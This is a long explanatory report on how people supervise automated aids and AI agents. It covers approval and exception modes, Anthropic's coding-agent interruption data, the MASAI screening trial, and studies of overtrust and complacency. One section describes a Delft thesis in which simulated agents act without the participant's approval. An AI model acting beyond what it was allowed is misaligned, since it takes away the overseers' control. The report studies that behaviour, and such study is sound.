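The US Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005) describes a largely automatic system whose operators were trained to trust its software. Such a system suits a heavy missile attack, but the 2003 Iraq war brought nine ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Suppose each flight passed a Patriot radar once, and the software misclassified one in 10,000 as a missile. It would flag about four aircraft along with the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its targets would be friendly. An operator who knew only that the software classified 99.99 per cent of flights correctly would see little reason to use her veto.

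### Coding agents that run until someone interrupts

Users of coding agents often choose to move from approval towards exception mode. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code use in late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

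Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent, letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

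Users who let the agent act without approving each command may catch more errors, but their interruption rate does not show this. In approval mode, a user can stop a bad command by refusing it, so she has less need to interrupt. When she stops approving commands individually, interrupting becomes her main way of correcting the agent.

| | Developer who approves each action | Developer who lets the agent run |
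|---|---|---|
| Errors stopped by refusing a command | 5 | 0 |
| Turns interrupted | 5 | 9 |
| Interruptions that stop an error | 2 | 3 |
| Total errors stopped | 7 | 3 |

The second developer interrupts almost twice as often but stops fewer than half as many errors. These numbers are invented, and the real result could be the reverse. Anthropic's data is consistent with either result.

Many interruptions are also unrelated to errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stopped the agent to provide missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases. In 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone. An AI model sorted the interruptions into these categories, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons.

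Experienced users may also differ from beginners in other ways. People who found the agent unhelpful may have left before reaching 750 sessions, and those who stayed may give it harder tasks, on which it makes more mistakes. Inside Anthropic, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This may be because the agent itself improved. To learn whether experience makes users better supervisors, researchers would have to count the errors in each group's sessions, including those nobody noticed.

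Interrupting a coding agent is also a weaker safeguard than vetoing a drone launch, because there is no countdown before each action. The user can stop the next command but not one that has already run. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a problem. One turn in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes, and few users are likely to watch closely for that long.

### When a veto is enough

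Exception mode is easiest to justify when delays do serious harm and mistakes do little. To compare the two at the station with four drones and eight decisions a minute, suppose the aid is right 90 per cent of the time, and the operator finds 80 per cent of the errors in the decisions she checks and never overrules a correct decision.

| Average per minute | Approval mode | Exception mode |
|---|---|---|
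| Decisions carried out | 5 | 8 |
| Correct | 4.9 | 7.6 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Left waiting | 3 | 0 |

Approval mode is more accurate than exception mode (98 per cent compared with 95) but completes fewer decisions. The modes differ in the three decisions that nobody checks. Exception mode carries them out, with an average of 2.7 correct results and 0.3 errors, while approval mode leaves them waiting. If waiting decisions are never carried out, exception mode is worthwhile as long as an error does less than nine times as much harm as a correct decision does good, because the aid is nine times as likely to be right as wrong. That might be true at a station where a bad assignment wastes a 20-minute flight, but probably not at one where it loses the drone.

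Cummings and Mitchell similarly consider exception mode potentially unsuitable for releasing weapons, where a wrong action can have very serious consequences, but more appropriate for reconnaissance.

Before relying on a veto, an organisation should time real checks during busy periods and compare those times with the countdown. Averages can mislead, as the example of decisions arriving in pairs shows. A button that extends the countdown, like the one in Reynolds's simulator, helps with the occasional difficult case. If the operator needs it for most decisions, the system is back in approval mode and decisions will queue again.

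An operator who can undo an action effectively has longer to veto it. If she can recall a drone during the first ten minutes of its flight, an error she notices after takeoff may waste nothing but fuel. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its public API, which developers use to build their own agents, are irreversible. Holding those for approval and letting the rest proceed would take little time, but something would first have to identify them.

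## Sending only some cases to the operator, and switching modes

In approval mode, the operator spends most of her time checking drone assignments that are already right. In exception mode, any assignment she has no time to check goes ahead. Routing mode is meant to send her only the assignments most likely to be wrong. An organisation can also switch modes during a shift, for example by having her plan routes by hand for ten minutes to keep her alert.

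### From score to audit

Routing starts with a score for each case. At the drone station, a program could score every assignment for the risk that it is wrong, using the age of the map, the distance to the nearest missile battery and whether a second route planner produces the same result. The station then sets a threshold. Drones whose assignments score below it leave at once, and the operator reviews the rest. The station can also use a second, higher threshold to block the riskiest assignments without asking her, much as Anthropic's automated check blocks some of a coding agent's commands. Someone then audits a random sample of the assignments that passed.

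The operator can catch errors only in the assignments that the threshold sends her. The table shows how this might work for 1,000 assignments, 100 of which are wrong. The last column applies the break-even rule to the assignments she reviews.

| Assignments referred | Errors among them | Highest possible detection rate | d/f must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.7 |
| 200 | 80 | 80% | 1.5 |
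| 400 | 92 | 92% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 9 |

Her overall detection rate is the share of errors that reach her multiplied by the share of those that she catches. If the station refers 200 assignments containing 80 of the 100 errors, and she catches 75 per cent of those 80, she catches 60. Referring 400 assignments would send her 12 more errors but double her work. If she then caught only 60 per cent of the errors she received, her total would fall to about 55.

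Routing also makes it easier for her review to help. When she reviews everything, she has to be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong assignment as a right one. Among the 200 referred assignments, the aid is right only 60 per cent of the time, so being 1.5 times as likely is enough. Most of the 100 assignments in the smallest group are wrong, and the station might do better to block them all and plan them again.

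### Confident errors

A routing rule that uses the planning aid's outdated map will probably miss the same errors as the aid. A rule based on the aid's confidence is no better, because the aid assigns high confidence to any route that stays well clear of the batteries on its map. The station could catch such errors only by setting the threshold so low that nearly every case went to the operator. A better routing score would use evidence the aid lacks, such as photographs taken this morning.

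Routing can make the operator trust the aid too little. It may also make her trust the routing rule too much, because she learns of the errors the rule lets through only if a flight fails and someone tells her.

A random audit can estimate how many errors are among the passed assignments. If 8,000 of 10,000 assignments pass, and an auditor finds five errors in a random sample of 200 of those, the best estimate is that 200 errors passed, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 90 to 460. Auditing only the passed assignments with the highest risk scores would miss errors made with high confidence, which have low scores. The auditor also needs better evidence than the map, or she will pass the same bad routes again.

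### One reader or two in breast screening

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray). The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in southwest Sweden, tested whether an AI system could identify the scans that need a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for nearly 106,000 women, randomly divided into two groups.

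In one group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One person read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10 (about 7 per cent of scans), so a low score never cleared a woman by itself. In the other group, two people read every scan without AI. Readers in the AI group could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also display marks on suspicious areas after first reading the scan without them.

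The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that rate and the share of cancers found at screening. The other figures in the table come from Hernström and colleagues.

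| Result | One or two readers, with AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening found 29 per cent more cancers in the AI group, with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The group's interval cancer rate was 12 per cent lower, but this could easily be chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers had aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and they narrowly did.

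The increase in the share of cancers found is harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply that only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared later (about 82, compared with 93 in the other group). Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers, so most of the additional ones would probably not have come to light within two years without AI. Finding some of them early may have helped the women, but others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that the additional cancers were mainly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase. This is encouraging, but two years is too short to know how many women benefited.

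Using one reader for most scans accounts for nearly all of the reduction in work, but it is unlikely to have increased detection. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which two readers found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader. The scores and marks more likely explain the gain. Lång and colleagues expected readers who knew the score to recall women more readily when the risk was high and less readily when it was low. In signal detection theory, this would be a shift of the reader's response criterion in the right direction. The trial tested all of these changes together, so it cannot separate their effects.

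### Where the threshold could go

Lång and colleagues break down the results by score for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group.

| AI score | Scans | Women recalled | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 14 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 212 |
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | About 5,000 |

If radiologists had not read the scans with scores of 1 to 7, they would have done about two-thirds fewer readings in this group. They would also have avoided 253 false alarms, but missed six of the 244 cancers that screening found. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed cancer does and what else the radiologists could do with their time.

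The table leaves out the cancers that both the software and the readers missed. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, ran the trial's version of Transpara on 117,709 older Norwegian scans. It gave a score of 10 to 87 per cent of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45 per cent of the 200 interval cancers, and 61 of them scored 7 or less. A newer version gave a score of 10 to 93 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found, but to no more of the interval cancers. An organisation that tests a routing rule only on errors its staff already catch will therefore overestimate how many errors the rule sends to them.

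Some interval cancers leave no visible sign at screening, so even a perfect rule would have had no good reason to refer them. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists looked back at 46 three-dimensional mammography scans, knowing that cancer had followed. They found no sign of it in 41 per cent. In another 39 per cent, they judged that someone had missed the cancer or that there was a small but significant sign. The software marked the wrong place in 24 per cent of the 46 scans, so a high score can send a reader to a scan without helping her find the cancer.

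MASAI used one AI system, one make of scanner and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at a single centre, but screening programmes elsewhere also found more cancers with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancers found per 1,000 screens in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 with AI, while readers' workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. These programmes did not randomly assign women as MASAI did, so other differences could explain part of the gains.

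### Trust in the MASAI trial

Hernström and colleagues suggest that readers' growing trust, along with practice, may explain why the increase in cancers found was 20 per cent among the first 80,000 women but 29 per cent overall. Subtracting the first results from the final ones leaves 94 cancers in the AI group and 59 in the other, an increase of about 57 per cent among the last 26,000 women. These numbers are small enough that the change over time could be chance. Even if it was real, the trial can't show whether trust or practice caused it, because trust was not one of its outcomes.

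The researchers told readers to recall women whose scores put them in the top 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but the readers recalled only 39 per cent of these women. Lång and colleagues warn that readers may not stay this independent, because evidence that AI is safe could lead them to depend on it too much.

In a separate survey of Swedish breast radiologists in late 2021, 25 of the 47 who replied said they would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2024, *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*). The survey was anonymous, so researchers cannot compare a radiologist's answers with her accuracy.

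### Who switches the mode

The operator's role can also change over time. In adaptive control the system changes the mode, for example from approval to exception mode when more than six assignments are waiting, while in adaptable control the operator changes it. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the example of an aircraft autopilot that the pilot can adjust at any time. Some researchers use the terms differently, and *Teaming With Technology* counts both as adaptive.

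Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a short return to manual work makes people better at noticing automation failures. Participants in a flight simulator tracked a target and managed fuel for three 30-minute sessions while automation handled the engine gauges. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over. Both arrangements improved later detection of failures.

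Manual work may have reminded participants what normal readings looked like, or broken the monotony. But if people are less accurate than the automation, they will make more errors in the cases they handle by hand. Suppose an aid is right on 95 per cent of 900 assignments, and the operator catches 40 per cent of its errors without ever overruling a correct assignment. Of the aid's 45 errors, 27 get through. If she plans the first 100 assignments by hand and gets ten wrong, the aid will make 40 errors in the remaining 800. She then has to catch at least 24 of them, or 60 per cent, for the total to fall below 27. The station could avoid the extra manual errors by having her practise on old assignments.

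### Switching by performance, by time or by choice

*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises a series of US Air Force experiments in which one person supervised several simulated drones. In one condition, an adaptive system took over more of an image-analysis task when the operator performed badly and gave work back when she did well. People performed better with the adaptive system than with a fixed level of automation, and they preferred it.

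The first version of this system tended to get stuck at high levels of automation. More automation improved performance, but the system did not readily respond by returning work to the operator. The researchers then made it easier for the level to fall than to rise. This kept operators more involved, and they still analysed images faster and more accurately than with a fixed level.

These gains may have had little to do with responding to the operator's performance. In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013), the level of automation changed with performance for one group and with elapsed time for the other. The groups did about equally well, so the changes themselves may have kept people attentive. But the study had only 24 participants, and the performance group had more changes. A stronger test would pair each participant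 in the performance group with someone who gets the same changes at the same times. If both groups still did equally well, a timer would work as well as a system that tracks performance.

Another experiment compared adaptive and adaptable control. When participants set the level for the image task themselves, they detected changes in a separate task slightly better but took slightly longer to analyse each image. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that choosing the level may keep people involved while adding to their work. The extra alertness might be worth the added work for a drone operator on a quiet shift, but she may have no time to manage the settings on a busy one.

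Adaptable control also makes the mode depend on who is on duty. Highly extraverted participants chose the level at which they had to respond only to veto the automation, while less extraverted ones chose a level that required their consent. However, the Army aviators who could choose when to switch on automation based that choice mainly on the task. Stations that let operators choose the mode should record it for each decision, because a single accuracy figure could combine results from approval mode on one shift and exception mode on the next.

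### Different levels in linked tasks

Changing how automated one task is can make the next task harder. In two of the experiments that Ruff and Calhoun describe, participants first assigned new imaging tasks to drones and then changed the drones' routes to fit. Each step had either low or high automation. In the first experiment, participants finished both steps faster when the levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. In the second, which had a heavier workload, participants again did better on several tasks when the levels were similar.

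The researchers attribute this partly to mode errors, in which someone acts on a false belief about what the automation is doing. For example, a drone operator who has just assigned the drones by hand may assume she must also request new routes, when the aid has already changed them, or she may wait for the aid to send a route for her approval.

This complicates the advice to choose a separate level of automation for each stage of a task. Drawing the threat map by hand may help an operator notice that a battery has moved, but it could also leave her unsure what the software will do next. Adaptive control adds to the problem because it may change the levels while she works. Ruff and Calhoun warn that raising the level to help an overloaded operator could do more harm than good if it confuses her. Routing is less confusing when every referred assignment appears on a screen with a notice that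 it will wait for her approval.

### Reducing an agent's authority to repair trust

A system can also switch to a more restrictive mode after losing the operator's trust. *Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested this with 30 people who each led two software agents in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. About a third of the way through, the agents acted without the participant's approval. An agent then promised to do better. For one of the two groups, it also lowered its own level of automation and let the participant restrict its cooperation with the other agent.

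Kroon measured trust at three points and found that the reduction in authority made no significant difference to it. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect of roughly one standard deviation. Both groups also received a promise, so the comparison cannot show whether either response was better than doing nothing.

The thesis reports trust, workload and participants' use of the authority controls, but not how well the teams carried out the rescue, so it gives no evidence that performance improved. Lowering an agent's authority does not make its proposals more accurate. If the drone station switched its planning aid from exception to approval mode after a bad flight, the aid would still use the outdated map. The operator would have more time to stop the next bad route, but she would still need another way to know that the battery had moved.

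## When operators trust the automation more than it deserves

A drone operator may check an assignment, find nothing wrong and approve it with confidence, even though the route crosses a missile battery that moved last week. She may have trusted the planning aid too much. She may also have been distracted, thought a closer check wasn't worth the time, or looked at the relevant figures but been unable to tell they were wrong. Each cause needs a different remedy.

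### Code that passed its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise an AI coding agent on six short programming tasks. For each task, the agent wrote one function, which participants could read, edit and test. They could submit it only after it passed automated tests that they could not see. The researchers told them the tests covered only basic functionality.

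The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible failure, which made the tests fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it passed the tests but had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements.

Participants noticed the visible failures, but they could hardly avoid doing so because the tests had to pass before they could move on. They found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there is a result, or 39 per cent. Yet their average confidence that the finished code for these tasks met every requirement was 4.13 out of 5. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained. The paper reports average confidence only for tasks with silent defects, so it does not show whether participants were more confident in correct code.

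| What the function does | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up charges and refunds | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Merges duplicate tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again in the last step | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Builds a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Reports the status of machines | Keeps the first listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
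| Lists who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Merges overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

A manager who used these ratings to decide what to review would start with the tags, where half the participants had fixed the defect. She would have little reason to check the class times, where 11 of 12 participants had not fixed the defect.

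Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the other three. They then fixed 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent, but their average confidence hardly changed (4.17 before and 4.09 after). Practice may account for some of the improvement.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. However, they gave these ratings at the end of each task, so finding a defect may have made them feel they had been thorough.

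Participants rated their confidence in the finished code, not in the agent. A programmer may distrust an agent but feel sure that her own tests would have exposed any mistake. The experiment therefore shows that participants were too confident, but not that trust in the agent was the reason.

### Random advice about whether to fire

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested people's trust in a robot more directly. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, after which they answered again and decided whether to fire a simulated missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes,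 but not that its advice was random, and they never learned whether their answers were right.

| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

(The 41.3 per cent looks slightly too low. Participants changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, so the other figures imply at least 45 per cent.)

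The laboratory figures imply that when the robot disagreed, people changed about 72 per cent of their wrong answers and 53 per cent of their right ones. They had some sense of when they were wrong, but they still changed more right answers than wrong ones, because nearly three-quarters of the answers the robot disputed were right.

People who changed their answers were not especially confident afterwards, with average ratings of 48 out of 100 in the laboratory and 54 online. Yet online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. In both experiments, confidence rose by about 16 points when the robot agreed and people kept their answer, although the robot agreed at random and so gave no evidence that they were right. An operator may likewise feel confident simply because the aid agrees with her.

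### Trust that exceeds reliability

Lee and See describe overtrust as trust that exceeds what the automation can do. An operator who thinks the planning aid is right more often than it is will probably check it too little, or defer to it too easily when they disagree with it. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* adds that people who work with systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error, and most of them will never see one.

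The robot experiments are good evidence for this explanation because participants could not check the advice and had to decide how much to believe it. Suppose someone who is right 72 per cent of the time thinks the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. Given that belief, it makes sense to change her answer when they disagree, because she should expect the robot to be right in 61 per cent of their disagreements. But the robot's advice was random, so it would be right in only 28 per cent of their disagreements. Her mistake is overestimating the robot's accuracy.

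Online participants who rated the robot more capable relative to themselves also changed their answers more often. But they gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly to justify having followed it.

Higher trust does not always lead to less checking. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, trained 88 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and the researchers told participants to verify every diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

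Two of the four groups worked through 20 correct diagnoses over two hours. In the group that had not yet seen the aid fail, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, but participants did not check measurably less. On average, they looked at 92 per cent of the information they needed. The other group had seen a wrong diagnosis at the start, which sharply lowered their trust. Their trust slowly recovered, but they continued to look at 97 per cent of the information. This is consistent with other studies that found a weak link between trust and reliance.

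An organisation can test whether operators check an automated aid too little because they overtrust it. It can ask them to estimate the aid's reliability, then show them its actual record. If overtrust is the cause, their estimates should fall and they should check more, even if their workload and display stay the same.

### Attention on other work

An operator may also miss an error because she is busy with something else. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used the term "complacency" in 1993 for insufficient monitoring of automated functions. Automation bias is the related problem of following a recommendation instead of weighing the evidence. Researchers had usually studied the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model based on attention in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the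 automated task for a person's attention. On this account, a drone operator can know exactly how often the aid fails and still miss a bad route because she is answering the radio.

An operator can also look at the evidence without taking it in. At the end of each session in the spacecraft experiment, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of the 88 participants accepted it. Participants were also recording carbon dioxide levels every minute and clicking on an icon that appeared about twice a minute. Six of the 11 had not checked everything they needed to. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen when the researchers asked immediately afterwards. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, when it was much too low.

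Only one participant accepted the diagnosis despite being able to describe the evidence against it, which is the clearest example of automation bias. Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

Eleven people are too few to show how common each kind of mistake is, and those who had just accepted the diagnosis may have misremembered the readings to fit it. But a log of their clicks would have shown all five making a complete check, so a log alone can't show that an operator took in what she saw.

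A study by Dissanayake and colleagues offers a hint that closer attention after a visible failure may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task the agent did correctly came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks differed. The agent's correct work may also have restored participants' trust, so the result does not separate the effects of trust and attention.

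Taking away the operator's other tasks would be a better test. If divided attention is the problem, she should then catch more errors, even if her trust in the aid stays the same.

### Checks that seem to cost too much

An operator may know that the aid makes mistakes but think that finding them takes too much time. Checking an assignment is worthwhile if:

p × s × h > c

Here p is the chance that the assignment is wrong, s is the chance that a check would find and correct the error, h is the harm from the error, and c is the value of the time the check takes. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds and finds 80 per cent of errors, and each error wastes a 30-minute flight. If a minute of the operator's time is worth as much as a minute of flight, checking is worthwhile when more than about 1.4 per cent of assignments are wrong. She should therefore check an aid that is 90 per cent reliable, but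 not one that is 99 per cent reliable. If an error could lead to the loss of a drone worth as much as eight hours of flight, she should check even the better aid.

Her incentives may differ from the organisation's, because she spends the 20 seconds but someone else may have to deal with the wasted flight. Lowering her trust in the aid would not change those incentives.

Interviews provide the best evidence that people weigh the time checking takes against the importance of the task. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who described checking less when they were in a hurry or when a task mattered little. One participant in the later experiment also said that the programming tasks felt unimportant and that higher stakes would have led to more checking. People do not always know why they behaved as they did, so an experiment that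 varied the stakes would be stronger evidence.

Thoroughly checking an AI agent's work can be especially demanding. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a user may need to follow the agent's plans, tool choices and output, which it can generate faster than she can review them. Experienced developers therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. This saves time but fails when the tests do not cover the requirement that the agent broke.

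Someone who skips a check because it would mean giving up something else can appear to trust the automation too much. *The Development of Overtrust* describes a study in which people imagined going on holiday while a robot fed their cat. They could call home to check on the robot, but only by missing a jungle trip. The researchers treated skipping the call as overtrust, although a person might have doubted the robot and still preferred the trip.

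To separate the two explanations, a station could make checking quicker without changing the aid, perhaps by putting the fuel figures and the age of the map on one screen. If operators then check more while their estimates of the aid's reliability stay the same, the time checking took was probably part of the problem. Raising the penalty for errors would also test this, but it might make operators reject more good assignments.

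### Checks that cannot reveal the error

Some operators check often but miss the error because they don't know what to look for or what the evidence means. Most participants who missed silent defects had done at least one check beyond the required tests.

| What happened | Defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Participant relied on the compulsory tests alone | 6 |
| Participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
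| Participant tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| Participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose the mistake in the function that ignored refunds, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should then be zero. A participant could run the program several times without trying this combination and still feel that she had checked it carefully.

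Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident, perhaps because they did not know enough about which tests to run to notice the ones they had missed.

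The 23 cases with only general checks are harder to interpret. Some participants may not have known how to design a better test, while others may have decided it was not worth the effort. The two reasons can also reinforce each other. If a drone operator's 20-second check finds only 10 per cent of errors, the check is worthwhile only when at least 11 per cent of assignments are wrong. With an aid that is 90 per cent reliable, she would be right to stop checking, but the organisation might conclude that she trusted the aid too much.

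A station can test an operator's ability by asking her to sort right assignments from wrong ones, with plenty of time and no other work. If she still can't find the wrong ones, she needs better evidence or more skill, and lowering her trust or telling her to concentrate will not help.

### When a missed error shows complacency

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed error does not prove complacency. They argued that an operator is complacent only if she checked the automation less often than was optimal. When several displays need attention, even an operator who monitors them optimally will sometimes miss an error because she is looking at another display.

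Suppose the best possible schedule for monitoring a drone station lets the operator check the fuel display once every 30 seconds, and a warning there lasts 12 seconds. She will see only 40 per cent of the warnings. A second operator who checks once every 60 seconds will see 20 per cent. The second operator checks too little, but the first does not, even though she also misses most of the warnings.

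According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, definitions of complacency generally agree that the operator monitors less than is optimal or less than some standard requires, and that performance suffers as a result. Researchers often measure complacency by whether people miss an error or respond too slowly. These measures capture the poor performance but don't establish how often the operator should have checked the automation.

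Some researchers have calculated such a standard. *Attention control in a demanding dynamic time-sharing environment* compares how often people looked at four subtasks with an optimal rate based on earlier work by Senders. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a model of optimal monitoring to earlier data from a flight simulation in which one task was automated. People monitored constant, highly reliable automation less efficiently. This might suggest complacency, but their monitoring became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

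The answer depends on the costs researchers put into the model. In that flight simulation, the optimal schedule was the same regardless of the automation's reliability, but in the drone example, an operator should check a 90 per cent reliable aid and not a 99 per cent reliable one. The same operator could therefore seem complacent under one set of costs and efficient under another. An optimal schedule also covers only where and when someone looks, so comparing operators with it cannot reveal which of them looked at the nitrogen flow without taking it in.

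Organisations should still accept the objection when deciding whether to blame an operator. If she looked at the display as often as her other duties allowed, disciplining her will not prevent the next missed warning, but a longer warning or a second operator might. If she looked too rarely, the organisation should find out what it had told her about the aid's reliability and the consequences of an error, because she may have followed a sensible schedule based on wrong information. The charge of complacency is strongest when she knew the risk and skipped a check that she had time to make and that would have revealed the error.

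An operator who has the final say is not necessarily responsible in any useful sense. Dissanayake and colleagues argue that users can keep formal responsibility for an agent's work without understanding it well enough to judge it.

### Finding the likely cause

An operator's overall detection rate may be low either because she checks few assignments or because her checks miss errors, so a station should calculate the detection rate for checked cases separately.

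How busy an operator looks is a poor measure of how much she is checking. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent about 62 per cent of the task without typing, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed it, and may have been reading or thinking during that time. Task length can also mislead. Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when people fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, but the longer time includes the repair. Eye movements and heart-rate measures did not reliably distinguish the two groups of tasks. It is more useful to record what the operator checked and then ask her what she found.

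The causes often occur together, so an operator may fit more than one row of the table.

| Likely cause | Trust rating | Checking behaviour | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust exceeds reliability | Expects the aid to be right more often than it is | Checks little even with time to spare, and more after seeing the aid's true record | Low overall, but high in cases she checks properly |
| Attention is on other work | May match the aid's reliability | Checks less when busy, or looks but cannot recall what she saw | Falls as workload rises and recovers when other tasks stop |
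| Checking seems to cost too much | May match the aid's reliability | Skips slow or low-stakes checks, and checks more when it becomes quicker | Higher where errors matter to her or checks are easy |
| She cannot tell right from wrong | May be high or low, and differs little between right and wrong cases | Checks often, but uses the wrong tests or misreads the results | Low even in cases she checks with plenty of time |

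## When operators trust the automation less than it deserves

Suppose the planning aid sends a drone on a long detour to avoid a storm. The detour is correct, but the operator no longer trusts the aid because it lost a drone last week. She replaces the detour with a direct route, and the drone flies into the storm. If she often rejects correct plans, her high false rejection rate will push joint accuracy below what the aid would achieve alone.

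Distrust is the obvious explanation, but people also overrule good aids that they say they trust.

### Underuse without obvious distrust

*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment in which 126 people looked for a hostile ship among six on a screen. Each time a participant moved her own ship, the others moved too. The hostile ship either closed in on hers or copied her moves, but about a quarter of the hostile ship's moves were random. From the sixth move on, an aid highlighted the ship it ranked as most likely to be hostile.

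The aid picked the right ship 87 per cent of the time. Participants scored 75 per cent with its help, about 25 points higher than without it but 12 points lower than the aid. Overruling the aid explains only part of this gap, because a correct answer also required naming the type of hostile behaviour. Participants named the behaviour correctly in 93 per cent of the cases where they picked the right ship, so they must have picked the right ship about 81 per cent of the time.

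Participants agreed with the aid in 87 per cent of all trials and in 71 per cent of the trials where it was wrong. These figures imply that they rejected about 11 per cent of its right answers and 29 per cent of its wrong ones. They were therefore 2.7 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but with an aid this reliable, they would have to be 6.7 times as likely to be more accurate than the aid alone.

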